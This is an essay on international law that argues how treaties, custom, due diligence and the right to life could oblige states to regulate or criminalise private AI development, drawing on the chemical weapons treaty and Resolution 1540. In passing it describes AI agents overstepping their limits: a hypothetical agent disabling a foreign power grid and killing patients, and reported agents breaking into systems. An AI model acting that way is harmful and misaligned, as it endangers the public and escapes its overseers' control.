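# Obliging states to control private AI developers, and the penalties needed to deter research towards AGI

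## How a duty on a state reaches a private company

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, but international law mainly binds states. Governments that wanted to halt or slow dangerous AI work everywhere would therefore have to agree on a duty among themselves, and each would then have to impose rules on the companies and researchers within its jurisdiction. Treaties on weapons and pollution already apply to private people in this way. International law occasionally applies to individuals directly, as when an international tribunal tries someone for war crimes, but no such rule covers AI development.

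Private companies produce far more notable AI models than public institutions do. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list is hand-picked, but nobody seriously disputes the pattern. People in the field call the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models frontier developers.

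Governments might want to prevent the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at human level across the full range of cognitive tasks, or of superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all of those tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the terms in much this way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Superintelligence is their main worry, but they expect AGI to come first. They want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could quickly develop superintelligence.

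A judge or an inspector needs a more precise line than either definition offers, and lawmakers draw it in different places. Some bills define superintelligence so broadly that it includes AGI. Other rules limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute can be counted, but it is a shifting proxy for ability because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations each year.

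### From duty to penalty

Four things have to happen before an international duty changes what a company does. A state takes on the duty, and its legislature passes a statute that turns it into a rule for firms and people. An agency monitors whether they obey, and a court or regulator penalises those who do not. Lawyers call the domestic steps, from the statute onwards, national implementation.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) set up a chain of this sort. It requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, this means a ban in domestic law, physical protection of dangerous materials, border controls, and export controls backed by criminal or civil penalties. Prosecutors must charge a smuggler under a national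 statute, because the resolution itself contains no criminal offence.

The chain can break at any point:

- **No duty.** The state never joined the treaty, and no other rule of international law covers the activity.
- **No statute.** The state accepted the duty but its legislature did nothing, so the company is breaking no law at home.
- **No detection.** The statute exists, but the agency lacks the staff, the access or the technical skill to notice a violation.
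- **No prosecution.** Officials know about the violation and leave it alone.

A missing statute does not excuse the state. Article 32 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the standard statement of when a state must answer for a wrong, bars a state from using its internal law to justify failing to meet its obligations. Other governments can therefore complain that the legislature did not act, but their complaint does not make the company's conduct a crime.

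With AI, failure to prosecute is as worrying as failure to detect, because the government that would have to bring charges may see the company as a national asset in a race with a rival power. Both failures weaken deterrence in the same way. A rational offender weighs the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so even a life sentence deters very little if no prosecutor will seek it.

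### Where the duty comes from

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the articles on state responsibility and published commentaries on them in 2001, noted that a state's failure to meet an international obligation is a breach whatever the obligation's origin. But the origin matters a good deal to anyone trying to create a new obligation. For AI, the realistic sources are a treaty, a rule of custom, and a binding decision of the Security Council. A state can also bind itself by a solemn promise, as France did when it undertook to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but that depends on one government's willingness to make the promise.

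A treaty can specify compute limits, inspection rights and offences that each member must enact, but it binds only the states that join. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they guessed that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. These rough estimates show why a treaty with the wrong members could achieve little. One binding AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call it the first of its kind and object that it does not specifically address the danger of human extinction.

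Custom consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires them to, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of custom. It is disputed whether custom or general principle already obliges states to control dangerous AI; Druzin and colleagues argue that states do have such an obligation. Even if they are right, the general practice of states is too imprecise to supply a compute threshold or a prison term.

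Unlike a treaty or custom, the Security Council can impose a specific new duty on every UN member at once. It did so in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. But each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the United States and China are both permanent members. Stanford HAI credited the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, and South Korea, in third place, with five. So the Council cannot impose an AI duty on either of the countries where it would matter most unless that country agrees.

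### Whose wrong is it?

Suppose Halden, a company based in country A, builds an AI agent and rents it to customers. The agent malfunctions and disables country B's electricity grid for a week, and people die in hospitals that lose power. To hold A responsible under article 2 of the rules on state responsibility, B must show that an act or omission is attributable to A and that it breached an obligation A owed.

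Attribution is the legal rule that decides when conduct counts as the state's own. B might try to attribute Halden's conduct to A, but it would probably fail. The International Law Commission explained that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, but avoids this partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Halden's conduct would, however, count as A's if A's law had given the company governmental powers and it was using them at the time, or if it was acting on A's instructions or under A's direction or control. It would also count if A later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own. Verbal approval, such as a minister praising Halden in a speech, would not be enough.

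B has a better argument, which is that A failed to control Halden. A state owes due diligence, meaning that it must take reasonable measures against serious harm that others cause from its territory. If A let Halden sell powerful agents without a licence, a safety test or an inspection, the wrong is A's own omission, and B need not attribute Halden's conduct to A. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, reasoned this way about greenhouse gases in its climate advisory opinion of July 2025. The judges wrote that where a state has failed to regulate private polluters, the question of attributing the polluters' conduct to it does not arise. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, likewise bases a state's responsibility on its own failure to prevent or redress the harm.

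The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 involved both kinds of responsibility. Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy from the militants who stormed it. After Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the Court treated the occupation itself as an act of the Iranian state.

For AI, the due diligence argument is much more useful than the other, since most frontier developers are neither organs of a state nor under its orders. But B must prove that A could reasonably have done more, and because the technology is new, A will reply that nobody knew what reasonable measures were. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists factors that raise or lower the standard, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the probability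 and severity of the harm. AI experts disagree about several of these.

### Effort or outcome

How much B has to prove also depends on whether A promised to make a proper effort (an obligation of conduct) or to bring about an outcome (an obligation of result).

Suppose A had joined a treaty obliging it to supervise AI developers with due diligence. It licensed Halden and sent competent inspectors, but Halden fooled them with forged test records. A would probably have met its obligation, even though the grid in B failed. If the treaty had instead provided that no AI agent from A's territory shall disable another country's infrastructure, A would appear to be in breach, however good its inspectors were.

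Judges do not apply the distinction so neatly. In the climate opinion, the United Nations court called it useful but not necessarily "impermeable", and said that neither type is inherently more onerous. In *Colozza v. Italy*, a 1985 case about a man whom Italy had tried in his absence, the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had to achieve a result, a fair hearing. But the court then examined what more Italy could have done, which looks much like a test of effort.

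For a technology that might do irreversible damage, the timing of a breach may matter more than how the duty is labelled. Under article 14 of the United Nations text, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty when the event occurs. If the event is the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence, a finding of breach would come too late to be of much use. A state can breach a duty to pass a criminal statute by a fixed date, or to admit inspectors, years earlier, before anyone is harmed. The injured state does not have to wait for damage, because only claims for reparation depend on damage, and responsibility does not. Anyone drafting an AGI treaty therefore has good reason to include duties to legislate and admit inspectors rather than rely on a general promise to prevent disaster.

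Whichever kind of duty A has broken, A bears the consequences. It must stop any continuing wrong and make reparation for the injury. Halden pays nothing and its engineers face no court proceedings unless A's own law provides otherwise.

### Research, training runs and release

A legislature that wants to reach Halden has to decide whether to control its research, its training runs or its releases. Research produces new algorithms, training methods and ways of selecting data. A training run uses these to produce a particular model by processing large quantities of data on large numbers of chips. Release makes the model available to people outside the company, either as a downloadable file or through an interface that the company controls.

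Release is the easiest of these to observe, since customers have to know that a product exists. But a rule on release does not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself, and a company that had built an AGI might find it most useful internally, for doing more AI research.

Large training runs are harder to see from outside, but frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues think governments could find these chips through sales records, power consumption and intelligence work, and then monitor their use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets or the length of the training runs behind several of their largest models, but outsiders can still estimate the compute from what they know of the hardware and how the company uses it.

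Research leaves far less for an inspector to find. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small model, using equipment that any university department might own. The same work may be as useful for a medical tool as for an AGI project, so an inspector who found it would still have to judge its purpose. Better methods can also replace a great deal of hardware. Stanford HAI reported that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small openly available model, matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Its developers achieved this by pruning and curating data. If a government capped training runs but ignored research, models under the cap would keep improving.

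For this reason Scher and colleagues would have governments prohibit some research outright, and use interviews and whistleblowers to catch what chip monitoring would miss. Restricted research, meaning research that a law or treaty prohibits or allows only under monitoring, gives a control regime for AGI the least to observe, so the regime relies most on fear of the penalty there.

Whether that fear is justified depends on whom a regime binds and through what instrument, and on what happens to anyone who breaks its rules. A regime that is strong on one point may be weak on the other. Resolution 1540, for example, binds every member of the United Nations, but the Security Council let each member choose the punishment.

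## Whether existing international law already obliges states to control AI developers

States could take years to negotiate an AI treaty, and the United States or China could veto a Security Council resolution on AI. People who want governments to control AI companies would therefore benefit greatly if international law already required it. Lawyers have offered two arguments that it does. One relies on due diligence, a duty that courts developed in disputes over factory fumes, naval mines and river pollution. The other, which Druzin and colleagues put forward in 2025, combines the precautionary principle with the human right to life. The due diligence argument is fairly strong where an AI system does damage across a border, for instance by shutting down a foreign hospital's computers. Both arguments are weaker when the danger is human extinction, and on present evidence neither would oblige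 a state to ban AGI research.

### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state must not cause serious injury in another country by fumes from its territory, or let anyone else do so, provided that clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. Canada was therefore responsible for the damage even though it did not own the smelter. The tribunal awarded compensation and limited the smelter's sulphur emissions, but allowed it to keep operating.

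The International Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way about naval mines in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. Albania should therefore have warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, but added that a danger's presence on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and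 there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it.

The 2010 Pulp Mills case came closer to ordinary industrial regulation. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build mills on the river that separates it from Argentina, and Argentina sued. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. This includes passing good rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult before authorising the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had neglected to control pollution from the one mill that was running, and the mill stayed open.

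In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to a worldwide harm with millions of private sources. The judges held that the wrongful act is a state's own failure to regulate, since emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself wrongful under international law. The opinion is advisory and binds no one, but it carries legal weight, and 96 states spoke at the hearings, according to *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

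The judges also called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" and asked for heightened vigilance, because the best available science had put the risk beyond dispute. Governments have had decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but nothing comparable has settled whether AI could escape human control. So a court that followed the 2025 opinion closely would probably ask for ordinary rather than stringent diligence from a state that hosts AI developers, at least until the evidence improved.

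### The standard applied to a host state

Ordinary diligence can still be demanding. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* lists seven elements in the Court's standard: appropriate measures, scientific information, international standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notification of other states. As a hypothetical example, Australia could accuse the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of failing to supervise its frontier AI developers.

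Australia would first have to show a risk of significant harm. The judges measure risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and they require more care as either rises. Serious cyberattacks by AI agents would probably qualify. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026 among incidents linked to OpenAI, and a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The risk of extinction is much harder to assess this way, because nothing could be more severe and nobody can show how likely it is. If the danger came from a race among developers, the climate opinion would help Australia, because the judges accepted that many states and companies can create a risk together, even where it is hard to work out any one state's share.

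After such incidents, Washington could hardly claim ignorance of the general danger, but it might deny knowing about a particular attack. UNIDIR notes that a group of government experts at the UN took a fairly lenient line on this in 2021. They treated a state as knowing of a cyberattack if it was aware of the attack or had been notified in good faith, and they did not require it to monitor everything that happens on its networks. The climate judges were stricter about scientific information, which they expect states to seek. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, likewise argues in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that better technology raises the threshold of what a state should know. A government that declined to test frontier models would have a weak claim that it did not expect what they did.

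Arguing that nobody understands how the models work would not help a state much either. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys an opaque AI system is responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, regardless of its intent. The argument is about states' own cyber operations. It also applies to a state that merely hosts a developer, but with less force, because the host did not choose to deploy the system.

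Australia would then turn to what the United States had done. The climate judges expect legislation, administrative procedures, an enforcement mechanism, and enough vigilance to make them work. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study that covers events up to June 2026, the strictest AI bills in the American states failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A federal framework was still only a stated goal. The modest state laws show some diligence, but a judge might give little credit for requiring companies to do what they were already doing. The United States' capability would also count against it, because the judges endorsed the view that a state with a well-developed economy and government owes more care than a poorer one, and no state has more AI expertise to draw on.

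Australia could strengthen its case by pointing to a cheap measure that the United States had not taken. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract, suggests regulating the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Under this proposal, a state could carry out its own duty through these companies, because they can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. The abstract does not argue that the companies themselves owe a general duty under international law. The burden on each company would depend on how likely and severe the harm was, what the company knew, and how much control it had over the equipment and the customer. Possible rules include identity checks, reports of specified high-risk activity, and targeted suspension of service. Regulating cloud companies is sensible but leaves a gap. Google rents out computing power and also trains frontier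 models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself unless a public inspector checked it too.

International standards would help Australia less. The Court takes account of non-binding standards as well as treaties, but there are few AI standards that most states share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, as a result, firms can move to places with looser rules, and incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective. Without an agreed benchmark, the United States could argue that it regulates about as well as its peers.

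Australia's best claim may be procedural. Uruguay lost in 2010 because it failed to notify and consult, and Argentina did not have to prove any pollution to win on that point. The Court has also said that a state must assess the risks of a planned activity that may significantly harm another country. If an American company planned a training run expected to produce a model with dangerous cyber abilities, and the US government neither assessed the foreign risks nor told anyone about them, Australia could point to a specific omission. It would still have to persuade the Court to extend a rule developed for rivers and factories to AI.

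### Whether due diligence covers AI at all

The United States could object that no general duty of due diligence exists. Some governments told the Court in the climate proceedings that it does. According to *Doing the utmost* (2025), a commentary from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, the judges disagreed and treated due diligence as a standard for judging how well a state performs some other duty. Australia would therefore have to name that other duty, and the duty to prevent environmental harm does not obviously cover a hacked health portal.

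The Corfu Channel principle is a better candidate, since that case was about warships and mines. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply it directly to AI. They read it as requiring a state to take all necessary steps against acts that violate other states' rights, including acts by private parties, when it knows or should know that the acts come from its territory. One of their examples is using AI-driven recommendation algorithms to spread disinformation about foreign elections. They think the dispute about whether due diligence is a principle, a duty or a standard matters less than how far states must go to prevent each kind of harm. They describe the existing law as a "patchwork" of protective duties. According to Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026), the Geneva Conventions also oblige states to exercise due diligence in regulating how technology companies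 design and develop military AI.

Governments have been reluctant to accept this for computer networks. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but made the norm voluntary. UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about its legal status, how much a state must know and do, and how serious the harm must be.

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and its Special Rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered her first report in 2026. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states or had confined due diligence to a standard of conduct. In July 2026, Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to classify due diligence firmly, and urged caution about using environmental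 law as a template for other fields. An earlier study group at the International Law Association broke up because it could not find a workable way to compare the different fields.

Whatever the Commission decides, the Corfu Channel principle suits a cyberattack much better than it suits AGI research. It concerns violations of other states' rights, such as an agent shutting down Australia's hospitals, and an engineer in California who invents a better training algorithm does not commit one. The United States would breach the principle by tolerating the research only if it knew, or should have known, that the research would lead to such a violation, and the size of that risk is disputed.

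### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues try to remove this difficulty by arguing that states must act before the risk is proved. They start from the precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties have since applied the idea to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and covers a technology that many experts think could kill everyone.

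They then choose the right to life as the duty through which precaution could bind states. They argue that customary international law protects this right, as the main human rights treaties do, and that a state therefore owes the duty even if it has not joined those treaties.

Human rights law places no direct duties on companies. It developed to protect people against their own governments, and only states can violate it in the strict sense. The United Nations adopted guiding principles in 2011 under which businesses should respect human rights, but they are not legally binding. Halden, the imaginary company behind the blackout, would not have breached human rights law when hospital patients died. Its home state would not have broken the ban on arbitrary killing either, because that ban covers AI only where the state's own agents design or use it.

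States also have a positive duty to protect life from other people and from natural hazards, and Druzin and colleagues base their argument on this duty. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must have laws and agencies that can effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, these must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. If the same holds for AI, a state that leaves its developers entirely unregulated is already in breach, even if nobody has died.

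The duty extends to criminal law, so if an AI system killed people, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Some scholars suggest that designers should bear less blame for behaviour they could not predict, but Druzin and colleagues argue that someone who goes ahead with a system knowing that its effects are unpredictable and possibly grave deserves more blame. They admit that prosecution would be irrelevant after human extinction. A duty to prosecute killings also has limited value as a deterrent, because researchers who have hurt nobody have little to fear from it, and AGI research is dangerous mainly for what it may lead to.

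### A real and immediate risk

*Osman v. United Kingdom* is the most awkward precedent for this argument. In 1988 a London schoolteacher shot and wounded Ahmet Osman, a pupil he had become obsessed with, and killed Osman's father. The family complained that the police had ignored clear warnings. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities fail in their duty if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it, but it rejected the family's claim under the right to life.

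A complaint about AGI would fail this test because no one person is more at risk than any other, the danger is not immediate in the way that an armed attacker is, and experts dispute whether it is real. Residents near a Swiss nuclear power station faced a similar obstacle in 1997, when they could not show that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

Druzin and colleagues answer that *Osman* concerns the protection of particular people by the police, and that a broader rule governs hazards to the general public. The European Court has found a duty to regulate rubbish tips, reservoirs and hospitals without requiring an immediate threat to a named person. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that states must address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and may violate the right to life even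 if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting, compared waiting until the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The Committee later considered a complaint from islanders in Australia's Torres Strait about sea-level rise expected in 10 to 15 years.

This answer works for *Osman*, because a test designed for stalkers is a poor fit for regulating a chemical plant. But the decisions support it less than they seem to. Methane exploded at the Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993 and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities that this could happen. The Torres Strait islanders won on other grounds but lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect them. Neither decision found a breach of the right to life over a future danger whose existence scientists disputed.

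### How much weight precaution can bear

The argument therefore depends on the precautionary principle to make up for the lack of certainty, and lawyers disagree about whether the principle can do this. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars accept the principle but apply it only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite others who apply it more widely. They also cite a 2011 opinion from the law of the sea tribunal, which treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there are plausible indications of a risk.

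The judges in the climate case partly adopted that reasoning in 2025, writing that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what their duty to prevent environmental harm requires. On this view, precaution makes an existing duty more demanding, but a lawyer applying it to AI would still have to find the duty elsewhere. The right to life could be a source, but only if a court first accepted the disputed danger from AI as a reasonably foreseeable threat.

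Other critics accept that precaution is law but object to applying it to AI. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that regulation would sacrifice certain and substantial benefits to guard against a danger on which there is no consensus. Druzin and colleagues point to a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose book *Laws of Fear* is the best-known attack on the precautionary principle. He nonetheless favours a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and its probability cannot be estimated.

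That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments should do nothing until the danger is certain, but it does not establish how much regulation the danger justifies. A survey of opinion is weaker evidence than measurements, and Sunstein wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal. A judge could accept everything Druzin and colleagues say about the risk and still find that a state had done enough by requiring safety tests and incident reports.

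### Finding a court

A state with a good claim may still be unable to bring it before the International Court of Justice, which can decide a dispute only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction, in general or for that kind of case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given any. Consent would be needed even if a duty to control AI developers were owed to the whole world. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court placed the duty to prevent climate harm in that class, which makes it easier for states that have not suffered special damage to complain.

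Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly to get around this, because human rights tribunals take complaints from individuals. But the tribunals have little reach over the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States has joined the main treaty on civil and political rights but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it does not accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

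People have more legal recourse in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so people in Britain could complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the British government was failing to supervise it. People outside Britain would find this harder, because in 2024 the court refused to let six young Portuguese sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. The Inter-American Court has taken a broader view, and Druzin and colleagues rely on its 2017 opinion that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage that harms people beyond its borders.

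The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and the Court would not need the consent of the United States or China. The opinion would not bind them, but it could settle whether states already have a duty to control AI developers, and national courts and legislatures could then act on it. This looks like the most promising route for governments that want to establish a duty without a treaty.

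### Why the duty stops short of a ban

If the Court gave such an opinion and accepted both arguments in full, states would have to regulate AI developers seriously, but most could still allow AGI research. Due diligence requires reasonable measures, and in the cases that shaped it, the dangerous activity usually continued under better supervision, as it did at Trail. When the European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, it still left the choice of measures to the Swiss government.

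The right to life gives states similar freedom to choose how they protect people. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form the regulation should take. The right can also support an argument against a ban, since UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect life, for instance by limiting disease outbreaks. The Council of Europe's AI treaty expressly mentions bans, but it only requires each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses.

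Druzin and colleagues come closest to a prohibition in their discussion of the burden of proof. They suggest that a state should not let a product onto the market until its developer fully understands the potential harms, including any threat to human existence. If judges took that literally, no frontier model could be sold. But they concede that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and the judges in Pulp Mills declined to reverse the burden of proof. The requirement also would not cover unreleased models.

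Better evidence could change this. The judges who considered climate change held that due diligence becomes more demanding as scientific knowledge improves. If researchers established that no safeguard could make an AGI project safe, stopping the project might be the only reasonable measure left, and a state that allowed it to continue would then be in breach. Nobody has established this yet. When governments wanted a definite prohibition on chemical weapons, they adopted a treaty rather than rely on general principles, and it obliges each member to make it a crime for private people to build such weapons.

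## The chemical weapons treaty and Resolution 1540: states made to criminalise private conduct

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so nearly every government has already promised to outlaw private work on at least one dangerous technology. Resolution 1540 imposes a similar duty on every UN member and also covers nuclear and biological weapons. But many governments have been slow to pass the required laws. About a third of the convention's members still lack complete legislation, though it has been in force since 1997.

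### What Article VII requires

Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) forbids governments to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies ("natural and legal persons") from doing anything on its territory that the treaty forbids the state itself to do. Each member must enact penal legislation to this effect, apply it to its own nationals wherever they are, and give other members legal assistance.

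Each member must also have a National Authority, an office that deals with the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW notes that in a country with little chemical industry, this can be one or two people in an existing ministry. The treaty does not specify how severe the punishment must be. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act allows life imprisonment, but a member could set a much shorter maximum sentence and still comply.

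Under the rule on nationals abroad, a British chemist who makes nerve gas in a country that has no law against it can still be tried in Britain. But the rule covers only individuals. If Halden, the imaginary AI company, made chemicals and moved its production to a foreign subsidiary, the treaty would oblige its home state to apply the criminal law to its citizens who worked there, but not to the subsidiary.

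In March 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas they had made themselves, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and had no specific law against making sarin. It passed one the month after the attack.

The treaty's drafters also had to define a chemical weapon without outlawing the chemical industry, so they defined it by purpose. Any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or research, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called Schedules, determine what inspectors monitor, not what counts as a weapon. Novichok, the nerve agent that Russian agents used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, was not on any of the lists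 at the time, but using it as a weapon was still illegal.

### Inspectors in private plants

The Schedules sort chemicals roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use, and the treaty tightly limits who may produce them and how much. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

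Companies that handle these chemicals above set amounts have to report what they make or use. In Britain, they enter the data in a secure online database, and the National Authority sends the country's declarations to the OPCW (UK government, *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*). Governments report past activity every year and declare expected activity at their plants in advance. Most do so on time. OPCW (2026) lists 24 states with planned Schedule 1 activity for that year, and three states had missed the deadline.

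OPCW inspectors then visit plants to check the declarations. They must avoid undue intrusion and protect trade secrets, and the treaty requires members not to hamper peaceful chemistry. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that returns industry inspections to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once in twenty years, though inspectors visit the riskiest ones much more often. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but governments have been reluctant to use this power.

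The chemical weapons treaty does not require states to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical or other research purposes. The drafters could allow this because a few grams of a nerve agent, though deadly, do not amount to an arsenal.

### The thinner biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with private conduct in a single sentence, Article IV, which requires each member to do whatever is needed to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, storing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. According to CBW Events, a website that follows the treaty's meetings, this duty covers all activity within a member state, not only what its government owns or operates.

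"Prevent", the word used in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, is arguably stronger than anything in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, since a state could pass a criminal law and still fail to prevent a weapon. But Article IV does not mention criminal law, nationals abroad or a national authority, and the treaty has neither inspectors nor an agency like the OPCW. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The biological treaty is the weakest of these treaties, yet it covers what may be the likeliest private threat. In 2004 Pakistan's ambassador told the Security Council that terrorists were more likely to acquire biological weapons than any other weapons of mass destruction.

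### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

No treaty dealt adequately with private traffickers in nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian factory had made them, and Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

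According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a Security Council resolution to criminalise proliferation by private actors, and the five permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months. The speech came shortly before the ship was caught, so the Khan affair did not start the process, but it gave a vivid example of what the resolution was meant to stop.

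Resolution 1540 requires each state to pass laws prohibiting any "non-State actor" from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of this. It defines a non-State actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes ordinary companies as well as terrorist groups. The definition excludes anyone a government has lawfully authorised, which suited the countries that had nuclear weapons and meant to keep them. An AI resolution that borrowed this definition would have a serious loophole, because a government could exempt Halden by authorising its work.

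The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, but some members were uneasy about the Council's role. It usually deals with particular crises, and here it was setting general rules for countries that had never agreed to them. The record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows Pakistan's ambassador endorsing a general view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He pointed out that it has only 15 members, five of which hold both nuclear weapons and a veto. Spain's ambassador, whose country had co-sponsored the text, said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and was glad it had done so by consensus.

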